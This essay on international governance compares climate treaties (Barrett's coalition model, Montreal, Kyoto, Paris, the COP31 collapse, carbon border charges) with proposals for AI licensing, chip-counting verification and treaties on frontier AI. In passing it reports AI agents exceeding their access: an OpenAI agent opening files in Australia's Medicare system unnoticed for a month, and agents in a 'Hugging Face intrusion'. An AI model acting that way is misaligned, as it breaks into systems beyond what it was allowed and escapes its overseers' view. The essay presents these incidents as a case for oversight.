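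Licensing can prevent harm, but it also delays benefits, as the history of drug approval shows. An American reviewer held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. Congress made approval stricter in 1962, and Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, though the decline had begun a little earlier. A slow AI licensing process could similarly hold back a model that would help find a cure.

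Most licensing schemes would include the power to halt a model, which raises a further objection. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president could use this power against a company whose models produce content he dislikes. Cato wants a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and a requirement that the government defend any shutdown before a judge. Anthropic's draft bill sets such a threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An official can easily apply these numbers after a disaster, but has to act on a forecast to prevent one. A halt that took effect immediately and expired after two weeks unless a judge extended it would address most of this concern.

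The hardest part of licensing is deciding what an applicant must prove. A drug company can show the results of clinical trials, but no accepted test shows that a future model will stay under human control. An agency that demanded such proof would have to refuse everyone or approve applications on weak evidence. It could more sensibly begin with conditions that inspectors can check now, such as secure isolation of tests, prompt review of what agents do, a working shutdown procedure and a named person to call. OpenAI lacked some of these in the summer of 2026. A narrow licence would apply before the model existed and would cost large developers little compared with what they spend on training.

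## Climate treaties and their decision rules

No authority can force a country to join a climate treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of treaties on this fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party has its own reason to join and keep it.

### Why a treaty can stop at four members

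In a model with 100 identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including the one that cuts, so a country that cuts alone loses 7. Countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to cut, and they cut only if it leaves them better off.

| Countries in the treaty | Do the members cut? | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
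| 3 | No, because 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 × 3 − 10 = 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| 100 | Yes | 100 × 3 − 10 = 290 | No outsiders |

Suppose four countries have signed. A fifth would gain 5 by joining, but it gains 12 by staying out. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. The treaty therefore stays at four members. Together the 100 countries gain 1,160, which is 4% of the 29,000 they would gain if all cut.

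The stable number of members is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cutting emissions together. If each cut were worth 0.11 to every country instead of 3, the treaty would need 91 members, but full cooperation would gain each country only 1. In this model, treaties attract many members mainly when they achieve little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) uses a related model and finds that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. A treaty on AI between the few states with frontier developers might therefore be easier to sustain.

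Real governments meet every year, so they could threaten to stop cutting emissions if any country leaves. But if 99 countries carried out that threat against one deserter, each would give up a gain of 287. They would do better to forgive the deserter and renegotiate, and the deserter knows this. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) concludes that full cooperation may be impossible with three or more countries, and that it is often hardest when there is most to gain.

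The result depends on the assumptions. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) points out that economists came to expect small coalitions from examples that used particular formulas. Countries also differ greatly in size, and some care about their reputation. The example still helps show what a treaty has to change.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
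|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Emissions limits for rich countries | Each country writes its own pledge |
| Cost of staying out | No trade in these chemicals with members | None | None |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | Loss of trading rights and funding | A stricter limit in the next period | None |
| Participation | Every country | The US never ratified it, and Canada left | Nearly every country, but the US has left |

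Montreal's negotiators made staying out expensive. We can add this to the example by supposing that members stop trading with outsiders, and that every lost trading partner costs a country 0.1, whichever side it is on. A country deciding whether to join when 50 others are members compares:

Joining: 51 × 3 − 10 − 49 × 0.1 = 138.1

Staying out: 50 × 3 − 50 × 0.1 = 145

When 90 others are members, joining becomes the better choice:

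Joining: 91 × 3 − 10 − 9 × 0.1 = 262.1

Staying out: 90 × 3 − 90 × 0.1 = 261

Countries want to join only when more than 85 others are members. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators reduced the risk of membership stalling below such a threshold by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it.

Trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett argues that they believed it in this case because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. When Russia later threatened to break the rules, the other members made clear that they might restrict its trade, and this worked. More generally, he reasons that a penalty large enough to keep countries from leaving will also deter smaller breaches.

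The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and American officials calculated that the phase-out would benefit the US even if no other country took part. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Barrett thinks such payments are also needed to make sanctions fair, because some countries would otherwise be punished for not solving a problem that matters little to them.

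Under Kyoto, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels, according to the University of Oslo's *Lecture Notes 3*. Barrett complained that the negotiators had spent their effort on these limits before asking what they could enforce. In 2001 governments agreed that a country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the following period. But a country could avoid this penalty by refusing a limit for that period or leaving the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty.

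Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all the countries that stayed in the treaty had complied, nine of them by buying emissions credits from abroad. Compliance was easy for the former communist countries because their industry had collapsed after 1990. Full compliance can mean that a treaty is effective, or that it requires little more than its members would have done anyway.

The Paris negotiators gave up on setting limits and let each country choose its own pledge. Countries report on their progress and submit a new pledge every five years, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish them. Fifteen years earlier, Barrett had described broad but shallow treaties like this, in which every country takes part but does too little. He thought they could still be the best available choice where wide participation lowers the total cost, as it does for climate change.

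### The gap and the American exit

Global emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, according to a Mail & Guardian report on UNEP's latest assessment. UNEP's best pathway requires a 45% cut from that level by 2035, or about 26 billion tonnes a year, whereas current pledges would cut 6 to 9 billion. The gap between the pledges and the pathway is therefore 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year, about a third of all emissions.

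If countries carried out their pledges in full and kept making similar efforts, warming would reach 2.6 °C by 2100. If they also met their separate net-zero targets, it would reach about 2.1 °C, still above the Paris Agreement's upper limit of "well below" 2 °C.

This is worse than a year earlier, when UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if all pledges were met. One of the new report's authors attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

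The US has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted until the US rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. The second took effect in January 2026, and UNEP had estimated that it would add about 0.1 °C to projected warming. That month President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. That withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice. Neither treaty penalizes a country for leaving, though under the International Court of Justice's reasoning a country outside the Paris Agreement still has a duty to prevent serious harm to the climate.

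### How COP31 ended

The convention's members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. Besides technical decisions on particular subjects, they usually adopt a cover decision, which states what they have agreed overall. The 31st conference began on 9 November 2026 in Antalya, with Turkey presiding and Australia leading the negotiations. It ended on 22 November, more than 44 hours late, without a cover decision. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, the last conference to end without one was in Copenhagen in 2009.

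The two presidencies had proposed an "Antalya Pact". Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and accepted that the world would exceed it. The draft also aimed to meet 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035 and called for capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. It did not mention fossil fuels, although countries had agreed to "transition away" from them at COP28 in Dubai three years earlier. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

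European Parliament Research blames the failure on Russia and oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, which together blocked any mention of fossil fuels. It says more than 130 parties then refused a text that omitted fossil fuels. The EU's spokesman, the Irish minister Darragh O'Brien, told the closing session that fossil fuels were "the key driver of climate change".

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for Third World Network, which often advocates for developing countries, and they rely on unnamed sources for the private talks. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition, a demand that more than 100 developing countries did not support. They also say many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weak promises on money.

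The two counts can't both be right about the same demand, because fewer than 200 countries took part, but they may refer to different demands. Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 countries wanted the text to repeat the Dubai commitment. Chatterjee and Kung describe support for a "roadmap", a more detailed plan for carrying out the transition, which Brazil had launched the year before outside the formal process. A government could easily support repeating the commitment but oppose the roadmap. The countries didn't vote, so there is no record to settle the matter.

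The accounts agree that one group rejected any text that mentioned fossil fuels, another insisted on mentioning them, and either could block the decision. The exporters bear more of the responsibility for the dispute over wording, because they refused to repeat something they had already accepted. But the EU's position was also convenient. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the Saudi negotiator said Arab countries had caused less than 2% of past emissions, and that some critics called the EU's stand a "smokescreen" to avoid promising more money. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* likewise blames both fuel producers and the rich countries that resisted measurable promises of finance, including the EU, the UK and Japan.

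Countries nevertheless agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They arranged for the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with warming, to serve only the Paris Agreement. They also made decisions on technology and on support for workers who lose their jobs as economies move away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief calls several of the results limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed the 35% electricity target as a voluntary pledge.

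The most serious practical loss may be in money for adaptation. Countries had promised at COP30 to triple it by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on a starting figure, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Tripling $30 billion a year would mean $90 billion, while tripling $40 billion would mean $120 billion. Without an agreed starting figure, nobody can say whether a country has kept its word. Earlier obligations remain in force, according to 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*.

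### Why one objection is enough

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party formally objects. The climate talks use this rule by default, because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule. The climate convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, and the draft they considered in 1995 contained several options for voting. Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, opposed majority decisions on matters of substance, while rich countries wanted special protection in decisions about money. The members have applied the rest of the draft at every conference since, but they still need consensus to make decisions, including any decision to introduce voting.

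A chair can sometimes declare a consensus over an objection. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, saying consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, the chair brought down the gavel while Russia was trying to object. Russia retaliated the following summer by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent committees for an entire two-week session. Overruling an objection works only against a country with few allies. The chair in Antalya could hardly have ignored the EU and the UK, or the Arab Group if the text had gone the other way.

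The dispute with Russia led to an agenda item on how the convention takes decisions. Chatterjee and Kung report that countries failed to agree on that item in Antalya, so it moves automatically to next year's agenda. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said afterwards that there was "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the process.

### Would majority voting help?

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention so that a three-quarters majority could take decisions after all attempts at consensus had failed. This would avoid the deadlock over the rules of procedure, because the convention already lets three quarters of the members who vote adopt an amendment. However, an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of all members have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. Fifty of the 198 members could therefore block the amendment by voting against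 it or by not ratifying it.

Opponents of majority voting could probably find 50 countries. The Arab Group has 22 members. In Antalya, India spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which include China, and called on others to uphold consensus. Rich countries also have reasons for caution, because the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members and could use majority voting to pass resolutions demanding far more climate finance than the EU or Japan would pay.

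The fossil fuel language might not have passed a vote either. If 130 of about 195 countries had supported it, they would have had almost exactly two thirds of the votes, which is borderline under a two-thirds rule and well short of three quarters.

The larger problem is whether outvoted countries would comply. Suppose that in the example 90 countries vote to make all 100 cut emissions. Each of the ten outvoted countries could still leave, saving 10 and giving up only 3. Something similar happened after the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway used its right to object and still hunts whales commercially. Japan continued whaling under a research exemption, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

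The Montreal Protocol shows that voting can work when outvoted countries have strong reasons to stay. If attempts at consensus fail, two thirds of its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds all members. They have always managed to agree without a vote, perhaps partly because they know one is possible. A country that left would lose trade and possibly money from the Protocol's fund, whereas the climate treaties give countries much weaker reasons to stay.

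Majority voting would therefore be most useful for decisions that don't need the outvoted countries' cooperation, such as agendas, reporting rules and the baseline for adaptation money. It would also force governments to take a public position. It would do much less to reduce emissions unless countries that left the treaty faced serious consequences.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed making it expensive for countries to stay out of a climate agreement. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to persuade countries to join. A uniform tariff is also much simpler to calculate.

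He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in most or all regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 participation stayed low even with a 10% tariff. The club therefore works best at carbon prices well below most estimates of the damage from emissions.

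Nordhaus also assumed that non-members would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, which may be the weakest part of his argument. His uniform tariff would conflict with world trade rules. He proposed changing the rules, but that would require the cooperation of many countries the tariff would hit. Barrett noted that the Montreal Protocol's sanctions may have broken the same rules, though no country had ever complained. A tariff on all goods would certainly draw complaints because it would affect far more trade than a ban on a few chemicals.

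### Europe's charge on imports

The EU's carbon border charge resembles a club in some ways. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, at a price tied to that of EU permits, and can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits it gives its own producers.

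Suppose that a foreign steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, its government charges €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and EU permits cost €80. Once the charge applies in full, the importer pays:

2 × (€80 − €10) = €140 per tonne of steel

If the steelmaker's government raised its own price to €80, the charge would fall to zero and the money would go to that government instead. This gives exporting countries a reason to introduce carbon prices. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own emissions trading system, and the EU's charge was an important motive.

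The charge gives countries a much weaker incentive to adopt a carbon price than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it covers few goods. For example, a country might export $100 billion of goods to the EU, including $5 billion of covered products such as steel, and stand to lose $2 billion a year by adopting a carbon price. A 3% tariff on all these exports could cost it up to $3 billion, which would be a good reason to join. A border charge of 20% on the covered products would cost it only $1 billion, so paying the charge would be cheaper than adopting a carbon price. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing their emissions.

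Barrett doubted in 2000 that border charges were practical, because working out the emissions behind every traded product is almost impossible. The EU avoids most of this difficulty by covering only a few basic materials and using standard values where producers don't supply reliable data. But because the charge covers so few goods, it puts little pressure on other countries, and extending it to cars or machinery would bring back the problem Barrett described.

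Many developing countries object to the charge on principle. India calls it a non-tariff barrier, according to *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025). In Antalya several groups of developing countries criticised such "unilateral trade measures" along with the pact's other shortcomings. Under the 1992 convention rich countries are supposed to take the lead, but the border charge makes an Indian steelmaker pay the same price per tonne as a German one. Europe also burned coal for two centuries without paying for the damage, and it now plans to keep the revenue from the charge.

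The charge is still easier to defend than the critics suggest. It discourages factories from moving abroad to escape the EU's carbon price, and it does not favour European producers as an ordinary tariff would, because they pay the same price. But the argument about revenue is strong. Under the Montreal Protocol, the countries that threatened sanctions also paid for poorer countries to comply, while the EU has no comparable fund tied to its charge. Returning the money to poorer exporting countries to help them build cleaner plants would cost the EU little compared with its total budget and remove one of the best reasons to oppose the charge.

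The two sides are talking for now. COP30 launched a three-year dialogue on trade, according to C2ES (2026), an American climate policy organisation. Russia, however, filed a complaint against the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Even if Russia won, it might be unable to enforce the ruling, because the organisation's appeals court has no judges. Appointments to the court also require consensus, and the US has blocked them since 2017.

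## International institutions for advanced AI

A climate treaty needs most governments to join, whereas a treaty on frontier AI could begin with the US and China, whose companies train nearly all the most capable models. So far the UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments, and the US and China have agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Researchers and campaigners want much stronger bodies, some of which could forbid a company from training a model.

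### Six jobs for a world body

Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" and "a CERN for AI" call for quite different institutions. The table separates the functions they would serve.

| Job | Usual model | What the model does | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC | Scientists review published research for governments | Developers hold much of the evidence, and it dates within months |
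| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Governments agree on minimum safety rules for aircraft and airlines | People can use a foreign model over the internet |
| Incident notification | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 | Leaders explain their actions in a crisis | A government may not know what a company's agents have done |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Anyone can copy a model, and a copy weighs nothing |
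| Limits on training | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Most states give up nuclear weapons and keep access to civilian nuclear technology | The same chips train dangerous models and run harmless services |
| Joint development | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Countries share the cost and results of research | Particle physics offers little profit or military advantage |

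The IPCC gets some of its authority from having governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so they can't easily dispute it later. The procedure is slow, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years. An AI panel would have to work in months and persuade developers to share unpublished test results.

Countries can be penalized for failing to meet international aviation standards. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that Mexico's safety oversight fell below these standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the US until September 2023. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023. An international body would certify each country's regulation, and members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling chips to those countries. But aviation rules draw on decades of crash investigations,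 whereas AI regulators have no accepted test of whether a model will stay under human control.

The hotline worked because leaders knew what their own forces were doing. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes heading towards the fighting were going to help an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. By contrast, OpenAI took at least a month to discover that one of its agents had opened files in Australia's Medicare system. Washington can't explain an intrusion to Beijing if the company responsible hasn't noticed it.

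### What the nuclear analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies do most of the research, and experts disagree much more about the danger.

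Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings from arrangements that failed. Before applying a nuclear policy to software, it helps to know whether the policy worked only because uranium is scarce and easy to measure.

In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The Soviet Union refused. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, after each superpower had become able to destroy the other and both wanted to stop more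 countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

A treaty that freezes AI capabilities while the US is ahead could look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union. But waiting until both countries are equally frightened is also risky, since the US and the Soviet Union reached that point only after they had built thousands of warheads and gone through the Cuban missile crisis.

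Other works in the review concern secrecy and trust. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the wartime atomic bomb project and infers that an AI project could not rely on secrecy to gain time for safety research. Jeffrey Ding studied how the US shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that more complex technologies required closer cooperation and risked exposing more sensitive information. American and Chinese experts could therefore exchange general advice on testing AI models fairly easily, but would find it much harder to help each other secure a particular model.

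### Why inspectors would count chips

An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't see what a model is capable of by looking at it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs from the American company Nvidia, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in this supply chain involve one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers.

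A frontier training run needs a great many chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, spread over 100 days:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

These chips, with their cooling and other equipment, would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough, but developers are also planning much larger runs. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use 2,000 times as much compute and five gigawatts of power.

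Inspectors could combine several measures.

| Measure | What it would detect | What it would miss | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | A buyer who collects far more chips than it declares | Smuggled chips and chips from makers outside the scheme | Yes for new chips; older ones would need a census |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, added or rewired chips | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Yes, if governments allow it |
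| Usage reports with random checks | Registered chips busy with undeclared work | Whether declared work is what the owner claims | Partly; designs exist, but no treaty has used them |
| Location checks on the chip | Chips that have left the permitted area | Chips whose owner has disabled the check | Early versions exist |
| Training records on the chip | A run that is larger than or different from the declared one | Chips whose owner has broken the protection | No, still research |

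For the random checks, an auditor would send a chip a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be running something its owner hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so the owner's trade secrets are safe.

A few random checks can uncover a large violation. Suppose that a country has registered a million chips and secretly moves 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, to a forbidden run. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 100 are in the right place is:

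0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The country would therefore face a 95% chance of discovery from a single inspection. If it moved only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of discovery. Inspections would also have to be frequent. The IAEA aims to detect the theft of material ready for use in a bomb within about a month, and inspectors working to the same interval would catch a 100-day training run before it finished.

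A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that works roughly this way.

Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. The chips would have to be very hard to tamper with, since a state could take one apart in its own laboratory.

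### What would escape the count

A registry covers only registered chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is nearly five times the number that the run above requires, although the buyers probably scattered the chips among many sites. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as to TSMC's.

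The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance is also falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months. If this continued, the model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 450 in four. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered ordinary university computers, or restrict research into more efficient methods, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips.

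Developers can spread a training run over many sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Coordinating distant sites also slows training. Still, a state could hide ten medium-sized data centres more easily than one huge one.

States have also hidden large nuclear sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared, and Iran dug its Fordow enrichment plant into a mountain. American, British and French intelligence found Fordow before Iran admitted to it in 2009. Treaty inspectors would probably need similar help from spies and satellites to find an undeclared data centre.

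Counting chips cannot control who uses a model once its weights (the numbers that training produces) have been published or stolen, because anyone who has them can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company was secure enough to reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Limits on training would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents were running models that already existed.

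Counting chips is therefore a good way to find very large training runs for perhaps the next few years, but it could become much less useful if training keeps getting cheaper. It is also a poor way to control finished models.

### Three plans

Belfield's plan has four institutions that governments could build one after another. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs and assess their risks in advance, and might later require approval. An International AI Agency would then grow out of the existing network of government institutes that test AI models, and would harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the US and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project, whose last phase would be agreements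 with adversaries.

The second plan would stop frontier training. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022, and put runs above 10²² under supervision. People could keep using existing models.

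Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. The reason for such a small number is that 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 156 million seconds

The draft also forbids research that would reduce the compute needed for training or make cheating easier. The ban would close the biggest gap in compute limits, but governments would have to monitor what scientists work on.

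Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, set out the third plan in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the US to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement against it. Members would monitor data centres, whose construction is visible even in free satellite images. He urges governments to act soon, because better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

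| Plan | What triggers action | Enforcement | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A run above a compute threshold, now 10²⁶ operations and rising | Loss of access to advanced chips | The US and its allies first, then any country with certified rules |
| MIRI | A run above 10²² operations (supervision) or 10²⁴ (ban) | Inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort | A coalition led by the US and China |
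| Persuasion | An attempt to develop superintelligence | Export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation | The US first, then any willing country |

Miotti's trigger has the clearest purpose but is the hardest to apply. An inspector has to decide whether a model would be superintelligent before it exists, and a company can say that its next model will be only a little better than the last. A ban therefore needs a proxy such as MIRI's compute limits. These limits would also stop many models that are not superintelligent, which is a serious drawback if the danger is smaller than MIRI believes.

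Miotti responds to doubts about feasibility by noting that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But this precedent is only partly encouraging, because the NPT let five countries keep their weapons, four more have acquired them since, and fear of retaliation probably did as much as the treaty to prevent their use. Every country, including the two strongest, would have to comply with a ban on superintelligence.

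Belfield's plan requires less of countries at the start and gives them a reason to join, so it comes closest to a self-enforcing agreement. But the reward only matters to countries that need imported chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chip industry. Although Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind, the reward will lose value as it catches up.

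The US has also been restricting China's access to advanced American chips, regardless of what China does about safety. On 16 November it introduced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips in foreign data centres. A government that withholds chips to stay ahead can't easily offer them as a reward for good behaviour, unless it is prepared to give up some of its lead.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another's AI projects without a treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, just as nuclear powers deter one another by threatening retaliation. Each side would have to judge from outside when a project was close enough to justify sabotage, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

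### The United Nations and the September call

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss the report. Neither can inspect a company or issue binding rules, and both cover only civilian AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the US was one of two countries that voted against.

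The panel issued its first warnings just as governments were paying attention. On 21 September it said existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

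Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) the same week. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

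The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories of the call for global oversight of frontier AI. The call is also vague on the most important points. It creates no agency and names no thresholds, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate both.

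The signatories have more influence than this list of absentees suggests. The Netherlands, which signed, could restrict exports of the ASML machines that every maker of the most advanced chips depends on. The European Commission can already fine AI companies that sell in the EU. But neither could verify what happens inside an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

A UN agency would have two further problems. If it reported serious violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the US and China could veto any sanctions against themselves. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is also not a UN member. The second problem is solvable, since IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades under an arrangement that involves the US.

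### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day before he received President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

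The channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the US had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would each concern different officials. The channel also helps only if officials answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

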